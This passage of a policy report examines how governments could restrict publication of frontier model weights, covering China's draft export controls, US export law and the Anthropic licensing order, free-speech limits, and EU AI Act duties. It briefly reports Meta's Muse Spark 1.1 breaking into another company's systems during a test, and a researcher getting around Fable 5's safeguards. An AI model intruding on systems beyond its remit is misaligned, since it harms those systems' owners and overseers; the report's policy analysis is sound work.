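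Whether Britain counts as a host state depends on how companies are assigned to countries. Google DeepMind is based in London but is owned by an American company. Epoch attributes its models to both countries in one dataset and to the United States alone in another. An American restriction would probably apply to Google DeepMind through its owner, so Britain would not necessarily become a safe haven if it stayed out. British participation could still help, because the staff and files in London are under British law.

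France has the strongest claim to be the third member. Mistral previewed Large 4, its trillion-parameter model, in early October 2026 and promised to release the weights on 27 October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead*). It released them two days late. According to Stanciuc (2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*), Mistral had used the three weeks after the preview for extra training, which improved the model's scores in coding and cyber defence.

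Mistral calls Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding and says it trained the model in Europe. If it is right about coding, France is no further behind than China in at least one important skill. But this is the company's own claim, and we can't infer the model's skill at attack from good results in coding and defence.

The table's only estimate of France's lag is based on an older Mistral model, Medium 3. OpenAI's o1-mini had passed Medium 3's score on Epoch's index about eight months earlier. The estimate is weak because the bottom of Epoch's range for Medium 3 is slightly below the score of the original GPT-4, which was then more than two years old. France could therefore have been anywhere from eight months to over two years behind in May 2025, and Mistral's Large 4 may have changed France's position since.

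For the remaining states, the evidence shows only that capable companies exist. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) describes Cohere's models as tools for businesses that want to keep their data in-house, and HyperCLOVA X as a model optimised for the Korean market. It says the Emirati Falcon models focus on reasoning and running on smaller devices. These companies may be aiming at customers whom the frontier developers serve badly, rather than at the frontier. If so, a dangerous release from them is less likely soon, but their models' capabilities would still need to be measured.

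Our World in Data's *Highest MMLU score achieved by an AI model, by country of origin* compares countries' best models on a multiple-choice test of 57 school and professional subjects, but it combines France, Britain and Germany, and exam knowledge is a poor guide to hacking or laboratory skills. The 12-to-24-month column is therefore empty for lack of evidence, and several of the states below France may belong in it.

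There could thus be as few as one member or as many as nine, depending on how long a delay they want. Existing alliances do not match the list well. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) imagines an agreement between China and the members of NATO that leaves out some weaker developers. It would include 33 governments, most of which have no company near the frontier, and exclude South Korea, Japan, Israel and the United Arab Emirates. Finke treats this as a pessimistic case and thinks every state able to host frontier development would probably sign.

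### Training a model and adapting one

Some national models are adaptations of foreign ones. In March 2026 the Japanese company Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0, the largest model in Japan, with partial funding from a government programme. Its configuration files showed that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. DeepSeek had first published V3 in December 2024. Abeja, another company with Japanese government funding, built its model on Alibaba's Qwen, as did the makers of Sea-Lion, Singapore's flagship model.

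A developer that trains a base model starts without anyone else's weights and trains on enormous amounts of text. Adapting a model means taking existing weights and training them further, for example to improve the model's Japanese. This costs far less, but it requires another company to have published a model worth adapting. If China had restricted the release of DeepSeek V3, Rakuten could not have downloaded it and adapted it into its own model.

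A state whose companies only adapt existing models doesn't count as a developer state here, because those companies can't be the first to make a new base model's capabilities public. They could still make a published model more dangerous by removing safeguards or adding specialised skills. Restricting the original release would prevent both, whereas a rule in Japan or Singapore would stop only local companies from adapting the model, and everyone else could still use the same weights.

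Sakana AI, another Japanese company, depends on foreign models in a different way. It claims that its Fugu Ultra can match Anthropic's Mythos by using American companies' models as interchangeable parts. Publishing Fugu Ultra would not publish those models, and their owners could cut off its access. A high score from such a system does not make Japan a frontier developer, so a census has to check whether a system relies on other developers' models as well as how well it performs.

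### Could middle powers build one together?

A blueprint from Oxford for multinational AI development proposes that states without a frontier company pool their money, chips and researchers. Companies have already begun to combine across borders. Cohere recently made a deal with Germany's Aleph Alpha, which Axios links to Europe's wish to depend less on American companies. A release restriction might strengthen that wish by depriving these countries of new open-weight models to build on.

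Computing power may not be the main obstacle to getting near the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. That is less than a tenth of Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5, yet Kimi K2.5 scored only about two points lower. Training costs are also falling. A group of rich countries could probably afford a similar run, but a new project would have to acquire the experienced staff and earlier models that Moonshot already had.

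Data centres can also be built quickly. According to figures Finke cites, the fastest planned schedule for a gigawatt data centre is 12 months, and one frontier facility was built in about four. Finke worries about a state outside an agreement obtaining enough chips to match the members. At these building speeds, such a state could move up the census within a year or two, so the members would have to monitor chip purchases and construction as well as published models.

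A joint project's effect on the risk of a release would depend on who controlled the weights. If every participating government received a copy and could publish it, the project would create several new developer states, each able to act alone, which is the problem Bostrom and colleagues describe. If publication required every government's consent, any one of them could block it. A project that absorbed Mistral and Cohere under such a rule might leave fewer actors able to release a model on their own than there are now. The existing developer states would therefore have a reason to approach the project before it had a model to publish, and to offer it chips or access to their models in return for a binding rule on release.

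## What would China's proposed export controls do to model releases?

China's draft export controls would let companies keep publishing model weights. A company would have to report the release and obtain a licence, which the government promises to grant automatically. But the government could later start refusing licences, so the draft would give it much of the legal basis for restricting releases.

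China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology issued the draft on 16 October 2026 as part of Announcement No. 48. It would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. Of these, 23 concern AI and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. Six of the AI entries are bans and 17 are licence requirements, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide to the changes by the Beijing law firm JT&N.

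### What is in force and what is still a draft

China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) invited comments on the new entries until 15 November. But companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day of the announcement, and must keep doing so until the revised catalogue takes effect. A company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses someone abroad to use it, or lets the technology's owner come under foreign control. The ministry can add other cases by notice. The requirement also covers exports that had begun before 16 October but were not yet complete.

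Registration requires a company to report who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at what price, but not to ask for permission. The company also decides for itself whether its technology is on the list, according to the ministry's answers to reporters, reprinted in full in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, found no earlier revision of the catalogue that included a duty to register. It infers that Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license. The form also covers exports made without a contract. ChinaTalk thinks this may refer to open-sourcing, since a company that publishes weights signs no contract with the people who download them.

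At least two developers seem to have treated publication as subject to registration. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* reports that on 22 October, six days after the announcement, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster said DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed their open-sourcing and overseas licensing. A state outlet has an interest in showing that the system works smoothly, but the report suggests that registration did not delay either company for long.

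The draft's status since then is less certain. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still describes the entries as a consultation draft. This is only weak evidence that no final catalogue had appeared, because the firm appears to have written the article before comments closed. The previous full revision took about a year. *因时而变* (段, 鲁 and colleagues, 2024) explains that the ministry published a draft at the end of 2022, narrowed several entries on new technologies in response to industry comments, and published the final version on 21 December 2023. That catalogue took effect the same day. The thresholds below could therefore change, and companies may get little warning when they do.

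### Which models the draft would cover

The draft entry on large models covers their "core technology". This includes weights, saved versions from during training, source code, the design of the model, and methods for training it or running it faster. An exporter would need a licence if the model met any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10^26 FLOP
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
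- it ranks among the top ten in the world

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) gives a narrower account, in which the size test applies only to models trained on "important data". JT&N and ChinaTalk treat important data as a separate test, as does 荣 (2026) in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article from the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang. Their reading is more likely to be right, because JT&N explicitly warns that a model exempt from the data rule can still fall under the other tests.

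No Chinese model released by 20 October reached the threshold of 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI estimates cited by ChinaTalk. The largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. Four models exceeded 2 trillion parameters: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. DeepSeek V4 Pro is smaller, but 荣 places it in the global top ten. The table applies the draft to some of the best-known models.

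| Model | Parameters | Test it meets | Weights public | Effect of the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Size | Yes | None on the published weights |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Over 2 trillion | Size | In an open version | None on the open version |
| ERNIE 5.0 | Over 2 trillion | Size | No | Exporting the weights needs a licence |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | Ranking | Yes | None on the published weights |
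| GLM-5.3 | Under 2 trillion | Depends on the ranking | Yes | None on the published weights |

Kimi K3 and the others can meet the size threshold but fall well short of the computation threshold because of how their developers build them. Many Chinese companies are short of chips and use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the model processes any given piece of text. One large Qwen model, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, has 2.4 trillion parameters but uses only 95 billion at a time, if its name follows the usual convention. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each word fragment in the training text. This model would therefore need about 175 trillion fragments to reach 10^26 FLOP, compared with about 7 trillion for a model that used all 2.4 trillion parameters at once.

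### How each test could go wrong

The computation threshold of 10^26 FLOP matches the one in the 2023 US executive order, and it suits American developers, who have plenty of chips, better than Chinese ones. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took about a seventeenth of that computation, yet it scored nearly as well as GPT-5. A Chinese model could therefore be dangerous while well below the threshold. The test could also catch a harmless model trained with a great deal of computation on poor data.

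Counting parameters works better for China, but developers choose the number. A company could design a model to fall just below the 2 trillion threshold, as ChinaTalk points out. Some models fall below it without being designed to. Z.AI's GLM-5.3 is one, and Epoch AI found that it could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. A very large model can also be mediocre, and size will become a weaker indicator of danger as models grow. In September, Alibaba announced plans for models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times. The ministry promises to update the catalogue and remove technologies that are no longer advanced, which would help if it acts quickly enough.

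The ranking test could catch a small but very capable model, but the draft doesn't name the organisations whose rankings count. ChinaTalk reports that it refers to mainstream testing organisations and large industrial platforms, in China and abroad. These may rank models by overall performance, special skills, number of requests, safety, training efficiency or something else. Different rankings often disagree, and a place in any one top ten might be enough to restrict a model's export. A cheap chatbot could qualify because many people use it, and another model could qualify because it ranked among the ten safest in the world. A dangerous model in eleventh place could escape the restrictions, even if it was more capable than anything in the top ten a year earlier.

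Timing is a bigger problem for a first release, because outside organisations usually rank a model after they get access to it. If a company publishes the weights of a model with under 2 trillion parameters on the day the model first appears, no public ranking will show that it needed a licence. By the time the model reaches a top ten, its weights are public and outside the controls. The government could close this gap by testing models itself before release, as Belfield's release gate would require.

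Other entries target dangerous skills more directly. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists a proposed export ban on technologies that use AI to write malicious code and disguise it from cyber defences, if they meet certain thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Exporting AI for finding software flaws would require a licence. It is unclear whether either entry would apply to a general model with these skills. If so, the ban could cover the models whose release most worries governments. If the entries cover only specialised hacking tools, a company could still publish a general model with the same skills.

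The draft also sets measurable standards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out many-step tasks with little supervision. According to 荣, an agent can qualify by breaking a task into at least 20 subtasks, with 80% accuracy in dividing up the work and a 90% success rate on the subtasks. An agent that just met this standard could still fail most 20-step tasks. If failures were independent and any one of them ruined the whole task, it would finish only about 12% of the time. The standard also measures a general ability to act, so an agent that books travel could meet it as easily as one that attacks networks.

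Other rules in the draft depend on a model's training data rather than its capability. The draft would ban the export of models trained on China's "core data" and offered as a service. Models trained on "important data" would need a licence. China's internet regulator defines important data broadly, as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. JT&N describes two exceptions. One applies if the important data was already lawfully public. The other applies if it made up no more than 0.1% of the training data, the model did not substantially advance core technology in the field concerned, and the developer took precautions that included keeping the data out of the model's answers. Because these rules protect secrets, they could restrict a weak model trained on sensitive records but not a much stronger one trained on public text.

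### Four ways to take a model abroad

ERNIE 5.0, for example, has over 2 trillion parameters, and Baidu keeps its weights private. Suppose the draft were in force and a bank in Singapore wanted to use the model.

Baidu could run the model in China and let the bank send it requests over the internet, which would not need an export licence. In answers reported for the state news agency Xinhua by 谢 and 黄 (2026) in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, the ministry excluded access through apps, websites and other software from the licence requirement. It gave this assurance for models whose export needs a licence, so the assurance may not cover a model trained on core data.

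The ministry also excludes "lightweight" versions that run on a customer's own device, such as a phone. JT&N notes that the ministry has not defined "lightweight" in detail, and advises companies not to rely on the label alone. The exclusion makes sense for small models that are not dangerous. But weights stored on a customer's device are much easier to copy than weights on Baidu's servers. If smaller models develop dangerous capabilities, a broad definition of "lightweight" would leave a serious gap in the controls.

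If Baidu installed ERNIE 5.0 on a server in Singapore, that would count as an export even if Baidu still owned and ran the model, because the technology would have left China. The ministry promises easier treatment, including automatic licences, when a company uses its own overseas cloud, where it considers the risk easier to control.

Baidu would normally need an ordinary export licence to license the weights to the bank for use on the bank's own machines. Getting one takes two steps, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Before serious negotiations, Baidu would ask the local commerce bureau for approval, and the bureau and the local science authorities would have 30 business days to decide. Baidu could then sign a contract with the bank, after which the Ministry of Commerce would have another 15 business days to grant or refuse the licence. The two reviews could take nine working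 weeks, plus the time for negotiation. Baidu would need to go through both steps even if it kept the intellectual property and licensed only its use, according to JT&N.

Baidu could also publish ERNIE 5.0 for anyone to download, and the ministry promises an automatic licence for doing so. The draft would therefore make it easier to release the weights to everyone than to license them to one bank. This would be a poor way to prevent misuse, because Baidu can enforce a contract with a bank but cannot control what anonymous downloaders do. The rule makes more sense as a way to keep valuable technology from passing unnoticed to foreign owners while letting Chinese companies keep the influence they gain from open models.

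### Would a first release need permission?

The official documents seem to conflict on open-sourcing. Technology that is already public through open-sourcing or academic papers falls outside the controls, but the ministry says that exports through open-sourcing will qualify for automatic licences, which would be pointless if open-sourced technology never needed a licence.

*中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), from the business news site Caixin (财新网), reports that the controls exclude models that companies have already open-sourced, while future open-sourcing can receive an automatic licence. This distinction makes sense because a model's weights are private before release. Private weights may meet one of the tests, so publishing them is an export that needs a licence. Once the weights are public, anyone may copy them without a licence.

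The exclusion covers only what a company has published, so selling the private training code behind an open-weight model might still require a licence. ChinaTalk adds that developers have a reason to release large models before the final catalogue takes effect, so that the models count as already public. The promise of automatic licences weakens this incentive, unless companies doubt that the promise will last.

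How much control an automatic licence provides depends on details the government has not settled. The ministry describes the process with a Chinese phrase that means roughly "report it and it can go". *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, translates this as allowing exports to "proceed upon registration". That description does not require a safety test or a waiting period. If a company could register and publish a model on the same day, officials would know about the release but have no time to find out whether the model was dangerous. Akin notes that the ministry has not published all the details of the easier procedures, and JT&N warns companies not to treat them as exemptions until the final rules appear.

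Technologies on the banned list may be an exception. Chinese law provides export licences for restricted technologies but not for prohibited ones, so an automatic licence presumably could not authorise the release of a model trained on core data or a system covered by the malicious-code entry. In those cases the draft could forbid a release outright. The company would still be the first to judge whether its model was on the list, and if the government discovered a mistake after publication, it could punish the company but not recall the weights.

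The case for acting through a few developer states assumes that governments can control publication, which requires a law, advance notice, and a willingness to refuse permission. China's draft would provide much of the necessary law and a little advance notice. To restrict releases in practice, the ministries could keep the same list of models but withdraw the promise of automatic licences, or grant licences only after a test and a delay. They have given no sign of intending to do this. They would also have to settle how an export rule applies to publication inside China. The ministry says the controls depend on whether technology moves from China to another country, but in its answers it does not address weights on a Chinese website that foreigners can access.

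The rules on foreign control could be more useful to such an arrangement. Manus, a Chinese company that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and in December Meta announced that it would buy the company. In April 2026, Chinese regulators used their powers over foreign investment to order the parties to undo the deal, and in August Manus announced that it was independent again, as 荣 recounts. ChinaTalk reads the new rules as a way to handle similar cases through export licensing, so that a company could not escape Chinese control by moving abroad. The same rules would make it harder for a developer to avoid a release restriction by taking an unpublished model to a country without one.

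### Safety, secrets or leverage?

The government gives safety as its main reason for the controls. A Ministry of Commerce spokesperson said that non-state actors could use AI that writes malicious code to attack critical infrastructure and defence systems, and that the controls would help keep AI under human control. The entries on hacking fit this explanation well. The tests for large models fit it less well because they measure size and rank. The lenient treatment of publication also fits it less well. The ministry also cites national security for the entries on solar panels in the same package.

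Other interpretations start from the catalogue's history. In recent years China has used it mainly for technologies in which it dominates world production, such as rare-earth processing. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]*, a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, takes the battery technologies added in July 2025 as a sign of China's confidence that it leads the world in them. ChinaTalk interprets the entry on large models as mainly protecting industrial secrets, and the entries on training data and hacking as mainly protecting the state. But it also quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi Jinping described protecting intellectual property as a matter of national security, so Beijing may not see these as separate aims. 荣 likewise describes the draft as the start of a stage in which "technology sovereignty" comes first.

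The draft can also be read as trade leverage. China added algorithms to the catalogue in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the app's American business. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told The Straits Times that the new draft was "more than routine maintenance" and a signal to the West. *陸收緊AI大模型技術出口 反擊美國封鎖人工智慧晶片*, an article on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, presents it as retaliation for American controls on chips. The ministry calls the revision routine and denies that it targets any country. The timing doesn't establish the motive, since Reuters had already reported in July on talks about limiting foreign access to China's top models. The draft is milder than a general limit on foreign access, because foreigners could still use the models as a service and download those that companies choose to publish.

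China's motives affect what it might accept in an agreement with other developer states. If it mainly wants to protect industrial secrets, it has little reason to restrict open-weight models, because their developers already give the weights away. If it wants leverage, it might trade limits on release for better access to chips, and might lift those limits in the next dispute. The ministry already offers easier exports as a benefit of partnership by promising more support for technology sharing among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. Fear of misuse would give China a reason to restrict releases even without such a trade, most likely after a Chinese open-weight model had contributed to a serious attack.

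## What can the United States and the European Union require before a release?

Neither the United States nor the European Union has a law that clearly allows officials to stop a developer from publishing a model's weights. US export law covers private transfers of technology but exempts publicly available technology. The US government tests new models only if their developers agree, and it reportedly does not test open-weight models. The EU can demand tests and order a model off its market, but most of its powers begin once the model is available there, and by then people may already have copied the weights.

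### How American export law treats published technology

The US Commerce Department restricts exports of technology that has both civilian and military uses. A company may need a licence to send such technology abroad, or to share it with a foreign national inside the United States, which counts as a "deemed export". But the department's rules do not apply to published technology. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* currently defines this as technology available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", which includes technology posted on a website that anyone can visit.

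Open weights normally meet this definition, but they might not if their licence limits who may pass them on, since that is a restriction on further dissemination.

The definition is less clear about a first release. Technology is published "when it has been made available", and until then the weights are private, so an official could argue that uploading them is an export that needs a licence. China's draft controls raise the same problem. But the Commerce Department has not taken this view, and when it wrote a rule on weights in 2025, it assumed that developers could publish them without a licence.

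The exemption already has two exceptions. Encryption software remains controlled after publication unless its source code meets separate conditions. Files that a 3D printer or similar machine can use directly to make a gun also remain controlled. Model weights resemble the gun files in that they do something when a person loads them into a machine. The department could try to add the weights of dangerous models as a third exception. It might be able to do this without Congress by changing its own regulations, but developers would probably challenge the change on free-speech grounds.

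### A control that left out open weights

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security created an export control, numbered 4E091, on the weights of any model trained with at least 10^26 FLOP. Sending these weights to any country required a licence, and the bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) set out a presumption that officials would refuse one. But companies with headquarters in the United States or 18 favoured places, such as Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, could receive the weights without a licence if they met security conditions.

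The bureau had written the rule to stop private transfers, and a note to the entry excluded published weights. Suppose an American developer had trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. It would have needed a licence to give a private copy to a bank headquartered in Brazil, and officials would probably have refused. But it could have published the same weights for everyone, including the bank, without one.

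Another note exempted a closed model if its training took less computation than it would take to match the most capable open-weight model using the best published methods. The bureau reasoned that nobody would steal a model weaker than one they could download. Each release of a stronger open-weight model would therefore also loosen the control on closed models. If somebody had published the weights of a model that took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to match, the developer with the 2 × 10^26 FLOP model could have sent its private weights anywhere without a licence under this entry.

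The bureau gave several reasons for exempting open weights. It knew of no open-weight model that had reached 10^26 FLOP, and it judged the best open models to be weaker than the best closed ones. It also valued what small groups did with open models, such as building translation software or studying defences against cyberattacks. It concluded that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks "for now", and promised to keep watching.

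Deleting the exclusion would not have been enough to control the models that now matter most, because efficient models such as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 fall far below the computation threshold. The bureau acknowledged that computation was only a proxy for capability and said it would consider better measures.

The control never had much effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the whole rule and would not enforce it. AGORA, a database of AI policies, lists the rule as defunct in its entry *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes 4E091 more cautiously as "currently not enforced".

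### The order to Anthropic

In June 2026, the department acted quickly against a model offered as a service. Anthropic had opened Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It was a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, particularly against hacking. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its launch, as reported in The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A researcher at Amazon then found a way around the safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told officials about it, according to Reddie.

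At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get an "individually-validated license" before exporting or transferring either model to any country, or to any foreign person anywhere. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. He cited export laws concerned with foreign military intelligence but did not explain why these two models needed restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers that evening.

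On 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts published a letter supporting the company. They had a practical interest in the outcome because people who defend networks also use these models to find flaws. Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the department the next day.

On 26 June Lutnick partly eased the controls, allowing Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. He did not mention Fable 5, according to Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026). So the government restored access to the less protected model first, but only for users it had chosen. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models after a Commerce Department review, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Lutnick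 said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

The order worked, although its legal basis was doubtful. The department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, using a power over emerging technologies that it had never used, according to an export control expert who spoke to Reuters. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American export control on a particular frontier model. But Anthropic's customers never received the weights, and other experts told Reuters that export rules do not cover remote access. The Bureau of Industry and Security had said in 2025 that its new control added no restrictions on using models through apps or other online services.

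Anthropic objected to the order but obeyed it, so no court had to rule on it. It said in its statement that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

None of this tested the government's power over open weights. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, a letter three days later would have come too late. Lutnick might have had more success with a letter sent before publication. Export law fits weights more naturally than remote access, because a file crosses a border when someone abroad downloads it. But the developer could reply that the law exempts published technology, and the outcome would depend on whether the exemption protects the act of publishing or only what happens afterwards.

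The government has also influenced releases without a formal order. Gold reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that in June the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small number of partners the government had approved. OpenAI said that such a process should not become "the long-term default". A request like this works best on a company with government contracts, American offices and a reason to fear a letter like the one Anthropic received, so Moonshot has much less reason to comply.

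### Voluntary tests for closed models

President Trump ordered officials in June 2026 to create a framework for reviewing frontier models. On 4 August the White House presented it to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and those at the meeting agreed to it. A developer can hand over a model for up to 30 days before release (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). Officials want a nearly finished version. They would keep it in a secure environment, log who uses it, and reportedly limit access even for the developer's employees.

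The government does not plan to publish the framework, which reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a risk to national security. A source familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Under Trump's June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and the tests used for that decision may be secret.

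According to several reports, open-weight models are outside the framework. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes an exemption for those made by American companies, while *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) describes one for open models generally. If so, the government offers to examine models it could still switch off later but leaves out open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released.

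MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a group of smaller technology companies to prevent restrictions on Chinese open models. He thinks they were right to oppose a general ban, but he sees no reason to treat a model's safety differently because its developer plans to publish it. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another company's systems during a test that a contractor had set up badly. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, which would apparently put it outside the review.

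Testers should measure what an open model can do after someone has removed its safeguards. The government could then judge whether publishing the model would be dangerous, which it could not do by testing only the protected version. This answers the common objection that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because anyone can remove them. It is a better answer than MacCarthy's, which is that people can remove safeguards from closed models too, although this is much easier with open weights.

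According to Nolan, some smaller developers also fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval, and companies that work with open weights do not know whether they could submit a model for review. An optional review for open models would help with both problems, but it still would not let the government refuse a release.

MacCarthy calls the framework "voluntary in name only" because companies that refuse to cooperate risk export controls. That is plausible after June. However, companies cannot know what would make the government act, and a court might not support the government if it did.

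In September the White House also reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, but the institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. An agreement among developer states would require members to trust one another's tests or share unreleased models. The United States is hesitant to share them even with a close ally, so it seems very unlikely to share them with China.

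### Would a licence to publish violate free speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution could prevent the government from requiring developers to get permission before they publish weights. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop people from speaking before a court has found that they did anything wrong. The main arguments come from two disputes over encryption in the 1990s.

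The mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program he had written as a graduate student, but the government told him he needed an export licence. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for him by two votes to one in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. The majority held that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people write and read, to exchange ideas. It also objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline for deciding applications, and that applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. The appeals court withdrew this ruling when it agreed to rehear the case with more judges. The government then relaxed its encryption rules, and the larger group never ruled.

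*Junger v. Daley* concerned Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio who wanted to post encryption programs online for his course. In 2000 a different appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to communicate. The court sent the case back to a lower court without striking down the licensing rules, which had changed in the meantime. It also said that courts should consider what code does as well as what it expresses, and that the government must show that the harms it fears are real.

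By analogy, a researcher who publishes weights is sharing a scientific result in the form most useful to other researchers, who can examine the weights, repeat experiments on them and look for hidden faults. A state that required a licence first would have to justify restraining that exchange.

Weights differ from source code, however, because no human writes them and nobody can learn much by reading them. They are closer to the machine-readable form of a program, whose status the *Bernstein* majority expressly left undecided. The government could argue that it was regulating a tool and that developers could still publish papers about how they built it. This argument is fairly strong because people mostly use weights to run a model, but it is weaker for researchers who study the weights themselves, and a court might protect publication for their sake.

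Even if weights are speech, a narrow safety rule might survive a First Amendment challenge. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another federal appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The judges accepted that the program was speech but allowed the ban because it targeted what the program did. Helping someone make a biological weapon is a far more serious harm than copying films. But the case concerned one program with a known function, whereas a general model has many lawful uses and its dangers may be disputed.

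These cases suggest that a release restriction would have a better chance if it named particular dangerous capabilities, relied on tests of the specific model, and set a short deadline after which the developer could publish unless officials objected. The developer would also need a quick appeal to a court. The June letter would be a poor template because it applied "until further notice" and Lutnick did not explain the danger.

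In 1979 a federal judge cited national security and temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case that year after a newspaper published similar information. A court order against one American developer would likewise lose its purpose if another company published an equally capable model.

No court has decided whether model weights are protected speech, or whether the government may require a licence to publish them. Until one does, American negotiators could promise to restrict releases in an international agreement without knowing whether the government could enforce the restriction at home.

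### What the EU demands of open-weight models

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, regulates general-purpose models, meaning those that can do a wide range of tasks. Since August 2025, developers have had to document these models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from the first two duties if they use a free and open-source licence and publish information about the model's design and use.

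This exemption does not apply to a model with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in 4E091 and in China's draft. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute, based on its capabilities or reach. That power matters for models from efficient developers, such as Kimi K2.5, which falls below even the European threshold.

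A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Because companies plan large training runs in advance, the Commission may hear about a model before it exists. The developer must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce its systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

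These duties apply to both open and closed models, but publishing the weights makes some of them harder to fulfill. A company cannot watch what people do with downloaded copies, so it may learn of an incident from the news. Protecting weights from theft has little purpose once anyone can download them. Risk assessment is the most important duty for an open-weight model because the developer can still act on the result before publication.

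A code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to comply with the Act. Companies that sign it, as Mistral has, promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and to send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model around the time they put it on the market. Each company makes that judgement itself, and neither the Act nor the code requires it to wait for the AI Office to agree.

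### What the Commission can order

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, and it can require access to the model and its source code to do so. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce that risk. It can also ask a developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Act calls these "requests", but a company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

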